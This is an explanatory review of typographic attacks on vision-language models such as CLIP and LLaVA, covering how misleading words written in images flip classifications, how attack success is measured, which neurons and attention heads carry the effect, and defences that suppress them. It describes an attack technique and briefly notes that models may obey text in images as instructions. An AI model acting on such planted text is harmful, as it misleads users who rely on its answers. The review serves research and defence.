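# Typographic vulnerability of vision-language models and its persistence across model generations

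## What is a typographic attack, and how does a model read an image?

A typographic attack places readable, misleading text in an image so that an AI model answers wrongly about what the image shows. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a photograph of a clock beside a sticky note with "taxi" written on it. A person asked to name the object will say "clock", but the model in the illustration gives 87.6% to "taxi" and 12.4% to "clock".

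The word on the note is the attack word. The models at risk are vision-language models, meaning any models that relate images to language. Some, called contrastive models, score how well an image matches a caption but don't write text. One example is OpenAI's CLIP, in which researchers first described the effect in 2021. Others, called large vision-language models (LVLMs), pass what they extract from the image to a language model, which writes an answer. Chatbots that accept photographs are LVLMs.

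*Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) gives the definition a formal shape. An attack a takes an image x whose true class is y and returns an altered image x̂ that carries the text of a deceiving class ŷ:

a(x, y) = (x̂, ŷ), where ŷ ≠ y.

An attacker only has to add text that names a wrong class, using any image editor or a pen. The class doesn't have to be an object. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, put words such as "REAL" on pictures and asked models whether each picture was a photograph or AI-generated.

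### How a contrastive model classifies

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture's pixels into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million images with their captions. Each training batch of N images and their N captions has N × N possible pairings, of which N are correct. Training adjusts both encoders so that the correct pairs score high and the others score low. For example, the embedding of "Pepper the aussie pup", a caption in the paper's diagram, should end up close to the embedding of Pepper's photograph and far from those of the other photographs in the batch.

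The score is the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Encoders that can do this can also classify images. The user writes each candidate label into a caption ("a photo of a clock", "a photo of a taxi"), the text encoder embeds the captions, and the model picks the label whose embedding is closest to that of the image. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on those particular labels. Westerhoff and colleagues average over many caption templates, including "a blurry photo of a" and "graffiti of a", so that the result doesn't depend on a single wording. They offer only two labels per photograph, the object and the attack word.

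To get percentages out of similarities, the model multiplies them by a fixed scale and applies the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into shares that add up to one. If t is the similarity of the image with "taxi" and c its similarity with "clock", then at a scale of 100

share of "taxi" = e^(100t) / (e^(100t) + e^(100c)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−100(t − c))).

The value of 100 is CLIP's own. The model learned its scale during training, with 100 as the ceiling, and the code page for OpenAI's *CLIP* describes the model's output as cosine similarities "times 100". Only the difference t − c matters in the formula, and for a share of 87.6% it has to be

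t − c = ln(0.876 / 0.124) / 100 ≈ 1.955 / 100 ≈ 0.02.

A similarity of 0.25 for "taxi" and 0.23 for "clock" would do it, give or take half a percentage point. (The illustration in *SCAM* names neither a model nor a scale, so this sum assumes CLIP's. At a scale of 10 the gap would have to be 0.2.)

So a high percentage can rest on a very small difference, even when the answer is right. In one of its examples, OpenAI scores an image against "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and "a diagram" gets 99.3%. By the same arithmetic, its lead over "a dog" is about 0.055. A written word that shifted the balance between two labels by less than 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, could turn a nearly certain right answer into a fairly certain wrong one.

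The percentages also depend on which labels the model is given, and it can choose "taxi" only if that label is on the list. The clock example has two labels, so the result shows how the model ranks those two, but not whether "taxi" would have beaten "watch" or "sticky note". With two labels, random guessing would be right half the time. Longer lists spread the percentages over more labels. In another of OpenAI's examples, which uses a hundred labels, the top label, "snake", gets 65.3% and the second, "turtle", gets 12.3%.

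### How an LVLM produces an answer

An LVLM answers by generating text, not by picking the largest value from a table of similarities. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built an open LVLM called LLaVA from existing parts, and its design is simple enough to follow from end to end.

The image encoder comes from CLIP. It cuts the image into square patches, 14 pixels on a side, so a 224-by-224-pixel image yields 256 patches. The encoder is a transformer, a network whose attention heads move information between positions, here between patches. A handwritten "taxi" may well spread over several patches, and the encoder has to combine the pieces before it can recognize the word. It outputs a grid of features, which Liu and colleagues call Z.

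The language model, here Vicuna, cannot use these features directly because its word embeddings are a different size. A projection converts the features to the size of a word embedding. In the first LLaVA, the projection is a single matrix W, and H = W · Z gives the resulting sequence of "visual tokens". *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the projection as a small multi-layer network, which later versions of LLaVA adopted, and treats the whole arrangement as the minimal template for models built around a language model.

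The visual tokens then enter the language backbone together with the user's question. The backbone generates its answer one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the image, the question and the answer so far. The visual tokens carry information about both the clock and the note, but no separate channel marks which information comes from writing and which from objects. The model can only tell writing from objects by using the features themselves.

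How Liu and colleagues trained the system matters for what follows. In a first stage, with 595,000 captioned images, they adjusted only the projection. In a second stage they adjusted the projection and the language model; the chatbot version learned from 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout. Whatever CLIP's encoder does with written words, LLaVA receives it unchanged, and only the later parts of the system can make up for it. (Developers of commercial models such as GPT-4V have not published their designs, which may or may not follow this pattern.)

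To test an LVLM on the clock photograph, Westerhoff and colleagues ask it what entity the image depicts, offer the options "(a) clock" and "(b) taxi", and tell it to reply with only the letter. This keeps the test close to the one for contrastive models, but the attack word then appears in both the picture and the question.

### Why the model should not simply ignore text

A model that ignored writing would be immune to the note, but it would also be useless for many tasks people want it to do, such as reading an invoice, a street sign or the label on a medicine bottle. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) measures this conflict with photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, by printing on each photograph the name of a category to which it does not belong. If a photograph of a dog has the word "teapot" printed on it, the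 correct answer is "dog" when the task is to name the object and "teapot" when the task is to read the word. An encoder that always reports the object scores 0% on the reading task, and one that always follows the word fails at naming the object, so no fixed policy towards text passes both tests.

Text can be good evidence even when the question is plainly about the object. The words "olive oil" on a bottle are probably the best clue to what is inside, whereas "taxi" on a note next to a clock is irrelevant to identifying the clock. The model therefore has to work out how the writing relates to the object. Lee and colleagues overlaid made-up file paths on images, some containing "fake" and some containing "real". The model treated a "fake" path as evidence that the image was AI-generated, but dismissed a "real" path as misleading. It had recognised the text in both cases, so recognising text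 and relying on it are separate steps.

### Misreading, overweighting and obeying

Text in an image can lead a model astray in different ways, and the remedies are different too.

A model misreads when it gets the words themselves wrong or fails to find them. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, produced 300 images with two overlapping texts, one in thin sharp outlines and one in soft shading. People could read both texts completely in 96% of the images. Six recent commercial models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families transcribed the outlined text correctly in 80% to nearly 100% of cases, but the shaded text in at most 1%, even with a prompt that told them where to look. When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines vanished and the same models read the shaded text almost perfectly, so the sharper text had been preventing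 them from reading it.

In overweighting, the model reads the word "taxi" correctly but gives it more weight in the answer than a word on a note should have. Typographic attacks exploit this failure. Better reading alone will not fix it, because a model has to be able to read a word before the word's meaning can mislead it. With an LVLM, one can often distinguish overweighting from misreading by also asking for a transcription. If the model transcribes "taxi" and still names the object as a taxi, misreading does not explain the error. A contrastive model produces no text, so researchers have to infer what it has read from the captions it scores highly.

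A model may also treat text in an image as an instruction and follow it, which is more a security problem than a recognition problem.

### How researchers measure the effect

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on images without the attack word. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the attacked images, in percentage points. The attack success rate is the share of images on which the attack produces the wrong answer. Researchers usually count only images that the model answered correctly without the attack word, because the attack didn't cause errors the model was already making.

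An invented example shows how far the drop in accuracy and the attack success rate can differ. A model correctly names the objects in 60 of 100 photographs. After attack words are added, it still gets 30 of those 60 right, answers 24 with the attack word and gives some other wrong answer for 6. It still gets the other 40 wrong. Accuracy has fallen from 60% to 30%, a drop of 30 points. The attack success rate is 40% (24 of 60) if success means that the model gave the attack word, and 50% (30 of 60) if any wrong answer counts. If the added text disturbed the image in a way that happened to make the model get 5 of the other 40 right, the drop in accuracy would shrink to 25 points. The attack success rate would stay the same, because it is calculated only from the 60 photographs the model originally got right.

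The gap between the drop in accuracy and the attack success rate depends on clean accuracy, which varies a great deal between tests. On the clean photographs of Westerhoff and colleagues, most models score above 90%, and with only two possible answers the drop and the success rate are close. In Lee and colleagues' work, the specialised detector Veritas++ recognised only 40.4% of the AI-generated images in one test set. Overlaying the label for "real" fooled it on 35% of those, or about 14% of all the AI-generated images in the set.

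Neither measure shows why an answer changed. Text covers part of the picture and adds sharp edges, which might cause errors whatever the words mean. Westerhoff and colleagues make their clean images from the attacked ones by painting over the word in the note's colour. The note stays in both versions, so it cannot explain a drop. The presence of writing still could, so researchers use a random-text control, which is unrelated text in the same format as the attack.

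As a control, Lee and colleagues used pairs of random words such as "piano basket", in the same font size and position as their attacks. Their results for Ivy-xDetector, another specialised detector, show why the control matters. On real photographs that the detector had judged correctly, random words changed the verdict to "fake" in 0.2% of cases and the label for "fake" did so in 17%, so nearly all of that effect comes from the label's meaning. On AI-generated images, random words produced the verdict "real" in 21% of cases, against 34% for the label, so without the control the label's meaning would have seemed to explain all 34%. Its meaning probably did contribute, because the label is much shorter than the control and covers less of the picture.

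## Why does CLIP confuse a written word with the thing it names?

The discovery came from a study of individual neurons, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). Each neuron in CLIP's image encoder outputs a number that rises when the picture contains the pattern the neuron learned to respond to during training. Goh and colleagues found neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to pictures of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". Another, the "finance neuron", responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$".

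Such neurons make CLIP easy to attack. OpenAI used a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each neuron's output by a weight and adds up the results, to see which concepts combine in a classification. The finance neuron contributes the same amount to that sum whether a china pig or a row of dollar signs activates it. When Goh and colleagues covered a picture of a poodle with dollar signs, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank. When they stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod. They called this manipulation a typographic attack.

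The labels in these tests included more than the object and the attack word. For a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" overlaid eight times, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* lists 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat", which ranked below "weasel", "remote control" and "hamster". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, all of this work used one version of CLIP, RN50x4. It is a ResNet, a network that analyses images mainly with small sliding filters, whereas nearly all the later studies of the mechanism use transformers.

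In the same month, Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tried variations by hand, with the 1,000 ImageNet categories as labels. CLIP classified an apple with "bee" written on it as a bee with over 98% confidence. The added text did not always change the answer. A small "bike" on a photograph of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence in the car but kept it as the top answer, while larger labels reading "mountain bike" and "oxcart" changed the answer. Black letters misled CLIP on a loaf of French bread, but red ones did not. On a crossword grid already full of other words, "meat loaf" had to be much larger than the surrounding text to have any effect. Changing "Granny" to "Grannie" was enough for CLIP to recognize the object again, but misspelled labels on a golf ball still misled it.

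Noever and Noever sum up CLIP's behaviour as "read first, look later". The phrase stuck more easily than the evidence justifies, since each finding rests on one or a few pictures and there are no success rates. It also describes an order of events inside the model that cannot be determined from its answers alone. Later researchers had to examine the model's internals, or retrain it, to find out why the written word has so much influence.

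### Can spelling be separated from content?

Some of CLIP's neurons respond to both a thing and its name, which suggests that the encoder represents the two together. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) tested the extent of this overlap in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*.

One experiment used only CLIP's image encoder, matching photographs to pictures of words on a white background instead of to text captions. The encoder picked the right word for 15.6% of the photographs in Places365, a collection of scenes, and for 10.6% of those in ImageNet. Guessing would succeed less than 0.3% of the time. A photograph of a playground shares no shapes with the letters of "playground", so the image encoder must have learned some connection through meaning. The connection is fairly weak, though, since the same model gets 39.5% on Places365 and 63.4% on ImageNet with ordinary captions.

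In the second test, Materzyńska and colleagues generated 20,000 meaningless strings of three to eight random letters, made a picture of each, and tested whether CLIP could match each picture to its string among the text encoder's outputs for all 20,000. It chose correctly for 61.8% of the pictures, compared with 76.4% for the same number of real English words. Almost none of the random strings can have appeared in training, so CLIP can evidently match letters in a picture to letters in a caption without any object to connect them. That ability might be separable from its other abilities.

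Researchers have separated spelling from visual content in CLIP's image embedding by learning a projection. The embedding is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a projection keeps some directions and drops the others. Suppose an embedding had two numbers, one that rose with the letters t-a-x-i and one that rose with the sight of a taxi. Without the first number, the model could still recognize taxis but could no longer read the word. In the real embedding, information about spelling is spread across many numbers, so training has to find which directions to keep.

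Materzyńska and colleagues left CLIP itself alone and trained a matrix W that turns its 512 numbers into 256. The training material consisted of ImageNet photographs, each in a version with a random word or nonsense string printed on it and a version without. In simplified form, the quantity to minimise was

L = L(object) − L(text) + γ‖I − WWᵀ‖.

L(object) is small when the embeddings of the photograph with and without the printed string are close to each other and to the embedding of the object's name. L(text) is small when an embedding is close to that of the string, so the minus sign makes training push the two apart. The last term keeps the chosen directions at right angles to one another and stops W from stretching or squashing the space. Without this term, accuracy on clean photographs fell to 12.9%.

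With it, the "forget to spell" model lost nearly all its ability to read. It matched pictures of real words to the right string 1.4% of the time, down from 76.3%. On ImageNet photographs with a word printed on them, accuracy at naming the object rose from 33.0% to 40.6%. Materzyńska and colleagues also took 180 photographs of 20 objects with 8 different attack words, and on these accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2%. This result is more convincing than the ImageNet one because W was trained only on computer-rendered text, while these photographs showed real scenes with real labels.

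They also trained the opposite projection, called "learn to spell". It recognised text best with only 64 of the 512 dimensions, and its accuracy at classifying objects in clean ImageNet photographs was just 0.2%. As a further check, they used each projection to steer an image generator towards a given word. A text detector found writing in the pictures 55 percentage points more often with "learn to spell" than with "forget to spell".

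So the written word and the object lie largely along different directions in CLIP's embedding. The confusion arises when the model compares image and caption, because cosine similarity combines all the directions into one number. The separation isn't perfect, since the projection also lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 56.7% to 50.4%. Some directions may encode both the word and the object, or text in a few of the photographs may have been helping the model. The projection works on the finished embedding, so it cannot show how the word got there or why training gave it so much weight.

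### Captions that repeat the text in the picture

CLIP was trained on captions from the web, which often repeat text that appears in the image. The caption of a book cover, for example, tends to contain the title. An encoder can match such an image to its caption by recognizing the written words, without learning anything about what else the image shows.

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), Lin, He and colleagues measured how often captions repeat words visible in their images in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-caption pairs. They ran a text-recognition system over every image and compared its output with the caption. Of the images, 54.6% contained text, and a third of all images shared at least one word with their caption. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% counting near matches, which should probably be included because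 text recognition makes spelling mistakes.

CLIP itself is partly responsible for this pattern in the collection, because LAION's creators used OpenAI's model as a filter and removed pairs with a similarity below 0.28. To test how shared words affect similarity, Lin and colleagues painted over the words that an image shared with its caption, filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels. Average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.299. Painting over areas of the same kind in random positions lowered it only to 0.334, so damage to the picture explains very little of the fall, and the shared words added about 0.035. That is more than the lead of about 0.02 that "taxi" needed over "clock" in the sticky-note example. In a filter, the same increase lets in pairs whose captions repeat the image's text and that might otherwise have missed the threshold.

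OpenCLIP, a family of open models with the same design, was trained on LAION-2B and so learned from its filtered data. Lin and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's CLIP on pictures of single words on plain backgrounds. The average similarity between picture and word was 0.317 for OpenAI's model and 0.368 for OpenCLIP, as one would expect if the filter had strengthened the effect. But the two models also differ in the amount and source of their training data, so the filter may not be the only reason.

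Better evidence comes from models that Lin and colleagues trained themselves, with the same settings but different selections from LAION-2B. With 12 million pairs chosen at random, a small transformer reached 31.4% accuracy on ImageNet. It reached 37.0% when none of the images contained text and 12.9% when all of them did. A second comparison, with 3 million pairs, separates the effect of text in the images from the effect of captions that repeat it. Accuracy was 13.1% for a random selection and 13.2% when every image contained text but no caption repeated any of it. It was only 1.3% when the images contained every word of their captions. The harm came from captions that repeated the text in the images, not from the text itself. Models trained on such captions were good at spotting words and poor at nearly everything else.

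Lin and colleagues trained a model on 100 million pairs from which they had removed every image with detectable text. Its similarity score for pictures of words was 0.163, roughly half that of OpenAI's CLIP. Its accuracy on ImageNet was also lower, at 52.6% against 63.3%, though the smaller training set may account for much of that gap, since OpenAI used four times as many pairs.

These experiments show where the reading ability comes from, but they do not fully explain the attack. Their main tests measure how strongly a model associates a written word with a caption, and none uses a photograph of an object, such as a clock, with a note beside it. A model that gives written words half the similarity should be harder to mislead with such a note, but Lin and colleagues did not measure an attack success rate. They inferred the cause of the bias from its strength on plain backgrounds and from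 general accuracy.

### Letter shapes or meaning?

CLIP labelled the apple with "beetle" written on it as "bee". Noever and Noever had chosen "beetle" because it was not among the available labels, and they interpreted the result as a shift to a related concept. But "beetle" also begins with "bee", so the encoder may have matched some of the letters rather than the meaning. This one example is consistent with both explanations.

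Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, built a dataset called ToT to test whether an encoder works with the meanings of words or the shapes of their letters. It contains pairs of synonyms, which share a meaning but look different, and pairs of paronyms, which look similar but differ in meaning. To illustrate, "sofa" and "couch" are synonyms, while "boat" and "boot" are paronyms. An encoder that works with meanings should place synonyms close together and paronyms far apart, and one that works with letter shapes should do the reverse.

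Wang and Ma measured the intrinsic dimension of the encoder's activations at each layer for both kinds of pair. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions needed to describe how the activations vary. A common estimate is the number of principal components, counted from the largest down, needed to cover 95% of the variance. A high value means the layer holds many details separately, and a drop from one layer to the next means the encoder is compressing them.

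Spelling and meaning competed in the early layers. In the later layers, the intrinsic dimension fell and the encoder became more accurate at telling meanings apart. Wang and Ma attribute most of this improvement to better discrimination between spellings, because words that the encoder represents as less visually similar are easier to tell apart, whatever they mean. The encoder clearly separated words by meaning only in the final block. Wang and Ma conclude that these models build their representation of text mainly from its visual texture.

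This fits well with the nonsense strings, which CLIP matched without any meaning to go on, and with the repeated captions. A caption that repeats the text in the picture trains the encoder to connect the shape of "taxi" with the caption "taxi". A typographic attack needs only that connection, not the word's meaning, because the attack word is normally one of the labels. Materzyńska and colleagues' playground test does show some connection through meaning, and Wang and Ma also find one in the last block. How much a typical attack depends on meaning remains unclear. One could measure this by writing "cab" on the note and offering "taxi" as the label, over many objects and many synonym pairs.

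### Which parts of the encoder carry the word?

In the transformer versions of CLIP, the encoder processes the image patches together with one extra position, the class token. The class token starts out the same for every image, collects information from the patches through attention heads in each layer, and ends up as the image embedding. Each head gives the patches and the class token itself weights that sum to 1, and the class token receives a mixture of their information in those proportions. If a written word affects the embedding, some head must have moved information about it into the class token.

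Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, first looked for the layers where this confusion arises. They printed misleading words at random places on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. At each layer of five OpenCLIP models, they trained one linear probe to identify the object from the class token and another to identify the printed word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy for the word stayed low through the first half of the network, then rose steeply and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every model. The rises came after attention layers, while the small networks between them (MLPs) tended to lower the accuracy of both probes.

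A successful probe shows that information is present at some point. The model may or may not use it. Hufe and colleagues therefore went on to individual heads. They took 10,000 photographs that contained little or no text, added words along the bottom edge, and calculated for each head

T = Σ (attention on the patches with text / attention on all patches),

where the sum runs over the photographs. On a grid of 14 rows with text in the lowest two, a head that spread its attention evenly would have a ratio of 2/14, or about 14%, per photograph. Most heads showed no particular preference for the text. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network, just before the layers where the printed word became easy to identify.

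The next step was to switch heads off. Going down the list from the highest score, Hufe and colleagues set each head's contribution to the class token to zero and measured accuracy again, on clean and on attacked photographs. If the change brought no improvement on the attacked ones, they left the head on and moved to the next. They stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row without an improvement. Nothing else in the network changed, and there was no retraining. This is the result for photographs from the 100 categories:

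| OpenCLIP model | Heads switched off | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attacked accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% |

Even with the heads switched off, accuracy on attacked images stays below accuracy on clean ones, partly because the printed word covers part of the object. For comparison, Hufe and colleagues located the text with a detector and blurred it, which raised accuracy to 68.5% in ViT-B and 79.6% in ViT-G. Switching off the heads gained about nine tenths as much accuracy as blurring in ViT-B but only two thirds as much in ViT-G, so much of the word's influence in ViT-G must bypass those heads.

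Switching off attention heads tests whether they affect CLIP's answer. In ViT-B, switching off eight of the 144 heads left results on clean photographs unchanged and turned a net fifth of all attacked photographs from wrong to right, so the wrong answers must have depended on something those heads delivered. A heat map, which colours each patch according to the attention it receives, could have shown only that certain heads attend to text. Later layers might not use the output of those heads, or the heads might detect only that writing is present while others process its content.

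This is partly circular, because Hufe and colleagues left a head switched off only if doing so improved accuracy under attack. Photographs that played no part in the selection are a fairer test. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with attack words on sticky notes, ViT-L's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 71.0%. On Materzyńska and colleagues' 180 photographs, the gain was 31 points for ViT-B but only 10 for ViT-L. The method also worked on a CLIP model for skin lesions. Misleading words had lowered its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads selected by the same procedure raised it to 81.4%.

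As with the projection, the models became worse at reading. On a benchmark where the model has to pick the right word from a short list, ViT-B's score fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, and the larger models lost between 12 and 30 points. This supports the explanation, because the heads that carry the attack word should be the same ones that carry harmless words.

Hufe and colleagues also showed that the influence can be adjusted. For the selected heads, they fixed the share α of attention that the class token pays to itself and scaled its attention to the patches to total 1 − α. At α = 1, the heads bring in nothing from the patches. As α rose, the attack word became less probable and the object more probable. A figure caption in the paper reverses this direction, but the formula and the main text support the one given here. When shown a firearm with "banana" written on it, the model at first gave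 96.8% to "banana". With the heads' access to the patches reduced, it gave 75.4% to "firearm".

The heads seem to regulate themselves in a similar way. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B directs most of its attention to the class token when a picture contains no text, and shifts it to the patches when there is some. When a photograph with added text is compared with one without, the head puts more attention on the patches of the one with added text 88.7% of the time. In many of the apparent mistakes, the head was detecting a watermark or copyright notice already in the original photograph.

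### Following the route through the network

A list of the heads that matter doesn't show how they are connected. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) treats the encoder as a graph in which every attention head and MLP passes its output to later ones, and looks for a circuit, meaning the set of connections through which the attack takes effect.

Researchers run an OpenCLIP model on a photograph with an attack word and on the same photograph without it. Then, one connection at a time, they replace the signal it carries in the first run with the signal it carried in the second. They remove the connection from the candidate circuit if the attack still works about as well, and keep it if the attack weakens. The small set of connections that remains is enough to produce the wrong answer.

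To block the circuit, they calculate for each component the average difference v between its activations with and without the attack word. When the model later processes a new picture, they measure how far an activation h points in the direction of v and subtract that part:

c = (h · v) / ‖v‖², h′ = h − α · max(0, c) · v,

where α is the strength of the intervention. A component that shows no sign of the attack has a c of zero or less and stays as it is. Averaged over 13 attack words in large print, the attack success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy went from 57.0% to 55.8%. For small print, the success rate fell from 39.4% to 1.6%, at a similar cost. Overlays in the style of a bezel were more expensive to suppress. Their success rate fell to 3.1%, but clean accuracy dropped by seven points, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

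Żukowska and colleagues repeated the intervention on random circuits of the same size and did not get this effect. This control adds to the work on heads by ruling out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would weaken attacks. With large print, the original intervention restored accuracy on the attacked pictures to only 50.0%, although the model now hardly ever predicted the attack word. Most of the remaining errors must therefore come from something else, such as the area that the text covers or side effects of the intervention.

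Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for recognizing the same class from different samples of images. Two such circuits have an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. They take this as a sign that the model has several partly redundant ways to do the same thing. If typographic circuits are like those for object classes, no single one of them is "the" reading circuit.

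### Finding the heads without testing answers

In the experiments so far, the search for the components used the model's answers. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, find text-reading heads from the way they process a picture, without class labels. Any direction u in the space of a head's outputs can stand for a feature that the head might transmit. If A is the attention that a patch receives, V the amount of the feature in that patch, and F the attention-weighted average of V over all patches, then the effect of slightly raising the attention score of that patch is

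A · (V − F).

Suppose a patch with text receives 20% of the attention and has a V of 3, and the other patches receive 80% and have a V of 0.5. F is then 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. The patch with text gets a value of 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4 and the others together get −0.4, so the text drives this feature. A heat map of attention would have pointed to the other patches, because it shows only how much attention each patch receives, while this measure also includes what the head reads from the patch.

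Liu, Ye and colleagues choose the directions u at random. This can work because a single head operates in a much smaller space than the whole network, so if the head specialises in text, a moderate number of random directions will include some that respond to text. They then redirect all of the class token's attention in the heads they identify to the class token itself, which corresponds to α = 1 in Hufe and colleagues' experiment. They report that this improves CLIP's accuracy under attack more than earlier defences do, and they have also applied a variant to LVLMs.

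*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, also from 2026 and by the same researchers, replaces the random directions with learned ones. For each head, they train a sparse dictionary, a set of features of which only a few are active for any picture. They then calculate the average similarity of the pictures that activate each feature. One feature responds to Siamese cats, and its pictures all look alike. Another responds to pictures that have nothing in common except that they contain the word "Tamron" or "Tabor". Most of the heads they examine contain mainly one kind of feature or the other. A second score, based on the formula above, measures what share of a feature's activation comes from patches with text.

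The first score uses CLIP's own embeddings to judge whether pictures are similar, but those embeddings respond to text. If two pictures with the same prominent word had similar embeddings, a text feature could be mistaken for an object feature. The second score doesn't depend on this similarity judgment, because the text is at a known location.

Across five versions of CLIP and four sets of attacked images, Liu, Ye and colleagues report that accuracy under attack improved by 46.9% in the best case, with a loss of at most 1% on clean images. The size of the gain matters less for the explanation than how they selected the heads. They did so without looking at whether the answers were right, so the improvement was a prediction that could have failed. They also tried intervening in a head only when its output was unusually large compared with its output on pictures without text. This kept the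 protection with almost no loss on clean images, which agrees with Hufe and colleagues' observation that the most text-sensitive head is mostly inactive when an image contains no text.

### How far the explanations fit together

The projection and the interventions on heads both show that CLIP's ability to read can be removed with little damage to its recognition of objects. The projection does this at the end of the network, and the interventions do it inside. CLIP processes the word separately from the object and combines the two only in the final comparison with the captions. The study of LAION offers a reason for this separate processing, because reading greatly helps a model match images to captions when the captions are full of text copied from the images. Hufe and colleagues found a possible sign of the same effect in medical models. Their probes identified printed words more accurately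 from a CLIP model trained on X-rays, which often carry a letter "R" to mark the right side, than from one trained on skin lesions.

Studies differ somewhat on where in the network the confusion arises. Hufe and colleagues find the critical attention heads in the second half, whereas Żukowska and colleagues could weaken attacks by intervening only in early layers. Both may be right, because Hufe and colleagues probed only the class token and would have missed any processing of letters among the image patches before a later head passed the result to that token. This sequence would fit Wang and Ma's finding that spelling already plays a part in the early layers, while meaning becomes clear only in the last block.

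The heads cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Goh and colleagues discovered the effect in a ResNet, which has no stack of attention layers. The ResNet and the transformers were trained by the same method on captions from the web. It seems likely that CLIP learns to read because of the captions, and that the heads are how one type of network does so.

These findings don't fully explain why the word so often outweighs the object when the embedding contains both. Probes can identify the word at the last layer with near certainty, but they don't measure how much weight it has in the comparison. One plausible explanation is that a word copied from the image into the caption predicts that caption more reliably than an object does, because people can describe a clock in many ways but copy "taxi" exactly. Training would then have given the word more weight. Testing this would require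 training otherwise identical encoders on captions with different amounts of copied text, then measuring both the attack success rate and the influence of the text-reading heads. Lin and colleagues trained such encoders but did not examine the heads, and the researchers who intervened on the heads used models that others had already trained.

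## Do models that answer questions about images share the weakness?

LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder unchanged, so any correction for a misleading word must come mostly from the language backbone. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested how far the backbone corrects for such words, mainly with LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two open models from 2023. Both are long out of date, and their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the explanation that Cheng and colleagues drew from them is more general.

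The TypoD dataset consists of multiple-choice questions about photographs, in four tasks. In the first, the model names an object from ImageNet, and the attack word printed on the photograph is another ImageNet category picked at random. In the second, the model names the colour of an object, and the attack word is a wrong colour. In the third, it counts objects, and the attack word is a wrong number. In the fourth, it answers questions that need some general knowledge, and the attack word is one of the wrong options. The model is instructed to reply with only the letter of an option. TypoD-Base has 1,570 images, and TypoD-Large has 5,000 for each task.

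This is the accuracy on clean and on attacked images. The last row is the plain mean of the four above it:

| Task | LLaVA-1.5, Base | LLaVA-1.5, Large | InstructBLIP, Base | InstructBLIP, Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 97.8% → 35.6% | 97.9% → 45.4% | 97.8% → 66.4% | 97.9% → 65.6% |
| Colours | 89.5% → 59.5% | 89.2% → 72.0% | 86.8% → 59.5% | 79.0% → 61.7% |
| Counting | 74.4% → 40.0% | 88.6% → 62.1% | 84.2% → 58.4% | 85.6% → 39.3% |
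| General knowledge | 88.3% → 45.7% | 94.8% → 54.1% | 83.3% → 59.4% | 84.6% → 58.1% |
| Mean | 87.5% → 45.2% | 92.6% → 58.4% | 88.0% → 60.9% | 86.8% → 56.2% |

In the paper's averages for TypoD-Base, accuracy falls from 87.3% to 45.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 88.0% to 60.9% for InstructBLIP. These averages match the means of the task rows to within 0.2 points. For TypoD-Large, the paper's averages fall from 82.3% to 49.9% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 75.7% to 47.2% for InstructBLIP, but these are all well below the means of the rows. Weighting the tasks by size can't explain the mismatch, since each task has 5,000 images. The accuracy drops are less affected (32.4 points in the paper against 34.2 from the rows for LLaVA-1.5, and 28.5 against 30.6 for InstructBLIP), so the conclusion holds with either set of averages.

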